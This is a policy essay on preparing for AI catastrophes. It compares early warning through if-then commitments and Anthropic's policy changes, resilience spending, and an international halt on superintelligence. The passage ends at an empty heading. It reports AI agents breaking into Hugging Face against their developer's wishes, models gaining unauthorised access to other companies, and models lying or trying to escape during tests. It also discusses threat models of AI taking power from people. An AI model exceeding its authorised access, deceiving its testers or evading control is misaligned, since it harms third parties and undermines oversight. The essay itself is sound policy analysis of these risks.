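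Finally, some harms can be stopped only before a model's release. Anyone who has an open-weight model can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall it. Lawfare says that a few weeks' notice might have been enough for defenders facing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, but that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer to prepare. When defenses take that long, a test before release may be the last chance to prevent the harm. But if rival developers are close behind, holding back one model only delays the harm.

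### If-then commitments

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them, and consider the results when deciding on training, release and security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun earlier that year to work out what companies should promise to do with such results, according to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* by its policy director, Painter (2025).

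*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments that if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y and will delay release or further development until those safeguards are in place. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

In his main example, the capability is advising a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't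 release the model, or even keep it.

Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices would build and release a real weapon. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use an easier task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons. A developer can also set an alert threshold below the danger level and add safeguards when a model reaches it. A lower threshold gives earlier warning and catches more of the dangerous models, but causes more false alarms.

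If-then commitments appeal both to people who expect AI to be dangerous soon, because they get safeguards soon, and to people who think the danger is distant, because they expect to pay for little beyond the tests. Painter also observes that the commitments lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay the next model. METR advises companies on these policies, so Painter is not neutral, but Anthropic's record supports his claim to some extent. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block content about weapons, although it had not established that its model had crossed the threshold.

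Karnofsky expects the approach to work less well for harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may have to notice and correct as they happen. He also doubts that voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### What became of Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its alert thresholds were supposed to leave a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale between the alert and the danger level. Anthropic (2026) admits in its version history that it did not design its tests in one area to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The company dropped the fixed number in October 2024.

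By early 2026, warnings from tests had become hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results remained ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have stronger models by the time they finish, so no test could show in time whether a warning was false.

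Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that its own uncertainty made its case weak, and that governments moved slowly anyway.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to do alone. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can already make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as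 theirs. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, retains both promises and adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many outside observers believe the company broke its word. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if rivals didn't meet similar standards. They think it's better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

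On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It based this on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company's report on its newest model, dated 9 November, says that model had probably not met the threshold itself. Supporters of early warning want this kind of advance notice, but under the current policy it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop unless one of the two situations applies.

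### Government testing and reporting duties

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The latest UK Budget put another £500 million into advanced AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not say in its announcement how much each would get.

The United States also relies on cooperation. In May 2026 President Trump planned to sign an order asking companies to submit new models for government review before release, but he scrapped it hours before the signing out of concern for the private sector. He then signed a similar order with a shorter review, as Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recounts in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the government is to make classified assessments of models' cyber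 capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which also requires them to give the office their safety frameworks.

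California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the state may learn of a danger before a model is released. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

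The California law is less useful for near misses. According to National Law Review, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that defeats a developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a similar case would probably have to qualify as deception to count. The state can pass incident reports to the governor, legislators and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's first annual summary is due by 1 January 2027, and Johnson (2025) points out that the public will not be able to learn from it which models were involved.

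Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend mostly on news coverage, so they seldom provide early warning of a single incident. They can, however, reveal patterns across many cases.

None of this ensures that a hospital hears about a danger in time. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* proposes a system to connect people who find a dangerous capability with coordinators who sort the reports and defenders who can act on them. The California law gives the state a way to collect reports, but it helps a hospital only if officials pass the warning on.

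### A weekly council and the Manchester Compact

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Easterly proposed a more direct way to turn warnings into decisions. She drew on past disasters in which institutions had warnings and failed to act. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials in a federal AI risks council. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do now if it were true.

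The council would send a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario to a single White House official authorized to order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly believes this needs no new agency or law, because CISA has already brought competing companies together to share information about cyber threats. She would add a fixed schedule and someone accountable for the outcome.

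In terms of the worked example, Easterly's plan is meant to raise the share of alarms that officials act on, which can be worth as much as better detection. But a council that looks for the worst plausible explanation every week will produce many false alarms, and the official could learn to discount them. The plan also leaves each response to that official's judgment, whereas an if-then commitment fixes it in advance. War on the Rocks published a related proposal for a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, through which government and companies would exchange classified information. The security think tank CNAS (2025) recommends regular exercises and reviews after incidents, which would help show whether anyone can carry out the response.

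*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Burnham hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain is seeking this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact is still a proposal and has no reporting deadlines or penalties.

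### Monitoring as a substitute for action

A government with a testing institute, or a company that publishes risk reports, can appear to be dealing with a danger while postponing the expensive measures. Company policies do little to prevent this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, before it dropped its commitment to pause. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like halting development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

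If-then commitments are meant to prevent such evasion, but a demanding response gives a company a reason not to raise the alarm. Williams and Freund report that this was one of the justifications for Anthropic's new policy, since declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Dropping the pause may have made Anthropic's warnings more candid, but also less likely to lead to action. The value of a warning depends on both its candor and the action it leads to, so the change could have raised or lowered it.

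An outside evaluator doesn't sell the model, so it has less to lose than the developer does by raising an alarm. A government could therefore keep an expensive response in place and let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers it. The evaluator would need to see the evidence to make that decision.

### Who controls the signals

Most of the evidence about unreleased models belongs to the companies that build them. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, requests one. The company's leaders and oversight bodies judge whether the redactions are significant, and a review that the trust requests may stay private. At the parliamentary hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained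 that Anthropic had redacted much of the evaluator METR's published evidence on how the company uses AI. According to METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers.

Outside review can still expose weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

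Companies may also fail to notice what their own systems are doing. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, according to Easterly. After the intrusion became public, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery gives little warning if companies don't look for them.

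Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can test it without the developer's cooperation, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. Governments can also collect evidence from victims of attacks. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, including health, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports don't depend on an AI company's cooperation, but they come only after an attack.

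## The case for putting resilience first

Resilience depends less than early warning does on what AI companies choose to disclose. People who would fund resilience first agree on this, but their different premises lead to different budgets. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI capabilities to become harder to control as more organisations become able to build them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can forecast particular AI dangers well enough to plan around them. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, expects dangerous capabilities to spread after a delay, and wants society to use the delay to build defences.

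### When control gets harder

Bernardi and colleagues point out that training AI models is getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Better hardware and more efficient training methods push the price down. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more developers each year, and could one day reach private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider supervision on that scale impractical and undesirable.

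Safeguards built into models also leave gaps. Some developers release models without them, and Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. Restrictions also hinder good uses. A model that won't discuss virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to medical students. Bernardi and colleagues would therefore assume that a capability will spread and ask how to reduce the harm it does. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because deaths had risen along with traffic until then.

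Their cyberterrorism example shows how the three-step cycle would work. In the first step, officials describe the path by which an AI system could lead to harm. In this example, a small group with little fear of retaliation uses AI to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid and takes the grid offline, and people die in the blackout. Officials then look for evidence about each stage of that path, from model tests to reports of actual intrusions.

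The second step is to find and compare ways of breaking that path. Countries could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and grid operators could detect intruders sooner. AI tools could find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. If the attack succeeds, spare equipment, compensation for victims and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid would limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues give these measures as examples and don't rank them. Choosing among them requires evidence on what each costs, how well it works and how much it hampers legitimate activity. Sometimes the best measure hasn't been invented yet, as was once the case with airbags.

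In the third step, society carries out the chosen measures, checks whether they work and starts again with the risk that remains. This step can fail even when experts know what to do. The public and private sectors have to share an understanding of the problem, institutions need money and skilled staff, and governments may have to coordinate across borders. Societies took decades to act on smoking, for example, after its dangers were widely known.

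Bernardi and colleagues make a good case against relying only on controlling AI models. They say much less about how to divide money between resilience and early warning, because the cycle they propose needs both. Three of their nine recommendations concern measuring risks, outside scrutiny of developers and incident reporting.

### Planning without reliable forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly but gradually, with people and existing institutions in control.

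Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations that start from an estimate such as a 10% yearly chance of an attack. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method is available for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a policy would help or do harm. They therefore prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

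They think three kinds of resilience policy meet this standard, and call them "no regret" policies:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, for example through research on AI risks and more technical experts in government
- direct protections, which include defences against identified risks, legal protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems

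Open model releases and competition between developers would spread defensive tools, but might make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these measures separately and would pursue them cautiously, ready to change course.

Calling resilience spending "no regret" overstates the case when the budget is fixed. Money spent on hospital software can't also buy air filters, and choosing between them requires some view of which threat is more likely. The no-regret argument is strongest for defences against harms that already occur. Criminals already lock hospital records, so a hospital can estimate what offline backups save in ordinary attacks and count protection against AI-assisted ones as a bonus. There are no past losses from which to estimate the value of a defence that helps only in an unprecedented catastrophe.

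In May 2026 the two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By then they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They argue that to keep capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which AI research people may publish. They compare this with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They also point out that for years free tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and that defenders made good use of them.

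The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the premise of gradual change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will then overturn most assumptions about what it can't do. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research makes this prediction harder to dismiss. If the group is right, whistleblower protection and early warning would still be worth having, but open releases could be a serious mistake.

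### Accidents as a lasting cost

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, also sets aside the most extreme futures. Jackson builds on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads too quickly to contain. AI agents act fast and often work inside such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a permanent condition.

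A country should then judge AI by its benefits minus the damage it causes. In Jackson's illustration, one country gets advanced AI first, and a more resilient rival gets it later but suffers 5% less damage from accidents and misuse. The rival eventually gains more overall. The table shows how much this result depends on the size of the damage. The figures are invented, with AI bringing each country a benefit of 100 a year and the leader starting five years ahead.

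| Leader's yearly damage | Leader's net benefit | Rival's net benefit | Time for the rival to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 900 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | about 11 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience decides the contest only when damage nearly cancels the benefits or exceeds them. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the better scenarios, and assumes for simplicity that costs don't change over time. The paper also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed within a country, so a country could come out ahead in its analysis even if its hospitals bore much of the damage.

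Jackson's practical suggestions would be useful even without the contest between nations. A company can cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour. A power company can keep its manual controls working. Data centre operators can develop ways to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the rest, and local officials can decide in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown. Most such measures work before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning agent caused the trouble, which is an advantage because AI's part in an incident is hard to trace.

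But a careless supplier can still harm a careful company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers called this exposure a security externality, and worried that firms would underinvest in protection because other firms' weaknesses could undo it. Jackson suggests that businesses collaborate or that government take the lead, and says the paper is not an argument against prevention.

### The adaptation buffer

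Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. Their plan was to track advanced chips, guard the parameters of powerful models and build in safeguards against misuse. Toner's objection depends on the difference between the most advanced AI at a given moment and a fixed level of ability.

The most advanced AI models cost more to train each year, so a government can monitor them by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But the skill a model needs to help a novice hack a power grid stays roughly the same, and the cost of building a model with that skill keeps falling. If that cost fell as fast as the cost of matching GPT-3 did, a capability that took $100 million to develop would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. Toner compares this to a world in which a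 nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would therefore plan for the capability to spread and use the time before it does (the adaptation buffer) to prepare. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said the buffer starts when people can forecast a specific capability, rather than just worry vaguely about bioweapons. It can therefore start before any model has the capability.

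For cyberattacks, she would use the time to teach operators of critical infrastructure what is coming and help them change their practices. Governments would encourage companies to build the best new models into widely used security software before attackers had anything comparable. They would also plan for recovery from attacks that succeed. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for DNA and other key materials, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, preparing to scale up vaccine production, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She presents these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

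Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, which Toner supports as a temporary delay, and better forecasting can lengthen it by giving defenders an earlier start. Suppose hospitals need 15 months to replace vulnerable software, and a hacking capability becomes widely available 12 months after it first appears. If the hospitals start when an evaluation reveals the capability, three months after it appears, they finish six months too late. If a forecast convinces them to start six months before it appears, they finish with three months to spare. But if the government then takes four months to approve the money, they finish a month late.

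Toner's version of resilience first can't work without early warning, because governments would rely on a forecast to decide what to build and when. She praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun by 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's version needs much less warning, because they would invest in defences that are useful in many futures.

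Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar for cyberattacks in 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws before malicious hackers had an equivalent model. At least one unauthorised group had already got in through a vendor. Anthropic had announced Mythos in early April. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that by late June they no longer believed abilities like those of Mythos could be restricted to benign users.

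Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances very fast, society may face several new threats at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and she is pessimistic about how well it would cope. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and then there might be no buffer. She says the argument doesn't apply to loss of control over AI, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

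Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the further problem that defences against engineered pandemics might be so difficult that stopping the spread of models was the only option. Toner answered that the models would spread anyway. That is a reason not to rely on restrictions, but it doesn't show that the defences would be good enough.

### Turning resilience into a budget

Critics can fairly ask what a finance ministry should fund when it is advised to invest in "resilience". Narayanan and Kapoor's call to protect the free press and labour markets is open to this criticism, because nearly any social programme could count as resilience spending.

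Cybersecurity offers a more concrete answer. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on Estonia's experience since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. The group, which includes senior government officials and people from banks and universities, doesn't think a country can prevent every attack, so it aims to make attacks survivable. It recommends that a country first decide which functions must not fail, then protect the systems on which digital trust depends and set enforceable security standards. The country should also automate its defences within the law, prepare the whole population to help, and tell the public promptly what has happened.

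A hospital could turn much of that list into purchases, but it still wouldn't know how much to spend. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests studying how AI is spreading through society to decide which defences to fund first. A government might then put money into a particular bottleneck, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that a society's resilience should determine how much risk an open-weight release may carry, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. If someone could measure resilience well enough to apply this rule, a government could see how much more risk it could accept after an extra year of preparation. But a downloadable model crosses borders easily, so the limit everywhere would have to match what the least prepared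 country could handle.

### Slow defenders

An attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital must first find the money, test the software and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, although slow adoption is central to their view of AI's effect on jobs. The objection has become stronger in 2026. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have made discovering software flaws much faster, but not fixing them. According to Raieste and colleagues, the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes hours.

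In October 2026, a wave of critical flaws nicknamed "Black October" came to light. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. His optimism fits a large technology company better than a hospital, which usually has to wait for suppliers to fix their products and then find a safe time to install the update.

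Biology may favour the attacker even more. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that it may be much easier to use AI to design and release a bioweapon than to produce a vaccine and get it to a whole population, even if public institutions have far more computing power.

The slowness of defenders is a reason to start early, to favour standing defences, and to doubt plans that depend on a short buffer. If hospitals need two years to replace their software and the buffer lasts six months, the decision to replace it has to come before anyone has a precise warning. In that situation Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is more practical, although it will sometimes mean investing in the wrong defence.

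### Who pays

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But when a public hospital strengthens its defences, taxpayers pay for protection against a danger that a private company's product has increased. This arrangement could also make the danger worse, because a developer that pays for neither the harm nor the defences has less reason to delay a risky release.

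The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions on models may draw money and political attention away from repairing weak infrastructure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, supports public preparation but says it must reinforce AI governance, not replace it.

The organisation that builds a defence doesn't have to pay for it. Only a hospital can divide its own network, but an AI developer could cover the bill. Jackson recommends clear rules on liability and insurance, but notes that insurers may struggle to price AI risks, as they did with terrorism after 2001. Liability also requires tracing the harm to a particular company, which a tax on AI companies would not. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest such a tax to support journalism and the arts, and governments could fund hospital security the same way.

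OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes that governments set security requirements for developers and for the services that run their models, and that they invest in cyber defence. OpenAI sells security tools, so it stands to gain from some of that investment. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund work by those least able to pay, including open-source programmers, small businesses and local utilities. Some public money will be necessary in any case, because a national tax can't easily reach a foreign developer that gives its model away.

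## The case that neither is enough without limits on AI development

Some researchers think that model tests and hospital defences would both fail if people built a superintelligent AI and lost control of it, which is the outcome they fear most. They would therefore focus first on stopping anyone from building one. Limits on AI development compete with early warning and resilience for money and political attention.

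The best-known advocates of this position are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They don't count on a clear alarm beforehand. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the book's website, they argue that a system able to overpower humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop in time. Weaker systems may not do damage in proportion to their ability, and may misbehave only occasionally and in artificial tests, so that developers can explain each case away.

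On this view, resilience fails because a loss of control may leave nothing to recover. In a 2026 MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect humanity to survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, pandemics and wars, but not AI systems that permanently take power from people. A warning is worthless if no response can reduce the loss. The argument is that only halting development can reduce it, so a warning could be extremely valuable if it came before anyone had built the system and led a government to stop the work.

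Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would respond well to a clear alarm. They say people shrugged when AI models lied or tried to escape in tests, and point out that even COVID-19 didn't lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. They add that AI developers can't learn from failures the way other engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. When a model behaves badly, AI developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

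That criticism, from August 2025, is a little less true now. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators published a 91-page report and OpenAI announced changes to its testing and monitoring, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. But Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said afterwards that no lab had a robust solution.

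### What a warning shot would have to do

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that might move governments to act. Supporters of a halt argue that such an event would lead to restraint only if it came early enough, happened suddenly and surprised people enough to change their minds. The public would also have to blame AI and turn against further development, and governments would need a policy ready to adopt.

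A pandemic started by AI-assisted terrorists would be shocking, but it might be impossible to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might carry no sign that AI helped design it. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations, or the terrorists might have used a model they had downloaded. Even if AI's role were proven, the public might want more AI, because it would help develop the vaccine. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers demanding freedom to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

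An attack on a power grid or water supply would be easier to blame on AI, since an AI agent can work fast enough to show that it isn't human. But experts have predicted such attacks for years, and people may get used to them if they grow worse slowly. The most likely reaction is to buy AI tools for cyber defence.

Supporters of a halt to AI development worry that investment in resilience can displace prevention. A government that pays for new hospital software after an attack can say it has dealt with the problem, and pressure to restrict AI development fades.

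Events in 2026 support this only in part. OpenAI launched its $1 billion programme for defenders in September, but the demand for limits grew in the same month. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, called for slower development, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists the Hugging Face attack first among the causes of a wider shift in opinion. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The White House chose a much weaker measure, publishing an accord with six companies on 29 September that contains voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Calls for limits evidently continued despite the spending on defences, but the Hugging Face attack did not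 lead to binding limits.

### The proposed halt

Scher and colleagues have drafted the kind of policy that supporters of a halt want governments to have ready. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that they know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI models.

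The agreement would limit training by the number of calculations it takes:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ | banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Under 10²² | unrestricted |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit allows. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

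The coalition would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they support this one because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval.

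Scher and colleagues reject if-then commitments, which call for a pause only once a dangerous capability appears. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Their halt is closer to a standing defence because it would begin before the capability appears.

A plan to limit AI development would still depend on monitoring. Intelligence agencies would check sales records and electricity use for signs of hidden chips, inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. A government that accepted the plan would spend less of its warning budget on testing models for hacking skill and more on finding chips.

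Lead time would then run from the discovery of a violation to the completion of a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that it could be short, because a country that left the agreement would already have chips. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using AI, and to rely on inspection and enforcement. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could go further to disrupt a forbidden project. A false alarm could therefore cause an international crisis.

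### Which harms the argument covers

The claim that recovery is impossible applies to loss of control, but not to most misuse and accidents. A hospital can restore its records after an attack. If AI development halted, criminals would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, so the hospital would still need better software and offline copies. But it would have more time to put these in place, because attackers would not keep getting stronger models.

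Scher and colleagues reply that defences will fail against at least one new technology, perhaps a biological weapon, and that attackers may strike before defenders have finished preparing. This is plausible for engineered pathogens, but in cyberattacks the attackers' advantage depends partly on how defenders spend their money. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) attribute that advantage to infrastructure that runs for years without security fixes, and say that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is more resilient.

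Loss of control could also come slowly, if society hands its decisions to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push companies and armies into this, until switching the AI off would ruin them. Such a process would give plenty of warning and time to interrupt it. The argument for a halt is much stronger for a sudden loss of control, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider likely if AI systems carry out AI research at full speed without people. They think there may be only one chance to get it right.

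### Would smaller failures come first?

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that a catastrophe would come without a visible failure beforehand. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this assumption weaker than it used to be, because AI models are good at some tasks and bad at others, and their progress towards superintelligence might be slow or stall. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for that view because it was sudden, surprised experts and was clearly the work of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes.

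Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She is not sure that another one as clear will come in time, since later systems may hide their tracks better and companies may play down what they find. So even if smaller failures come first, no one can rely on getting another clear warning. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, reaches the same practical conclusion in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

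*Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that governments don't need a disaster before they act on AI. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before they had seen one explode. It says politicians who realise that AI threatens their own lives should take it as seriously as a possible war. The comparison also gives cause for concern, because those governments hurried to build nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament but never agreed on the details.

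Preparing for a warning helps more if a warning is likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clear warning would come before half of all losses of control, and that governments would respond with an effective halt 40% of the time. Waiting for a warning would then prevent 20% of the disasters. If a finished treaty and tested inspection methods raised the response rate to 60%, governments would prevent 30%. But if a warning came only a tenth of the time, the same preparation would raise the share prevented from 4% to 6%. Drafting a treaty in advance is therefore most useful if Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about warnings. If they are right, most of the benefit has to come from persuading governments to act without a warning.

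### Objections to a halt

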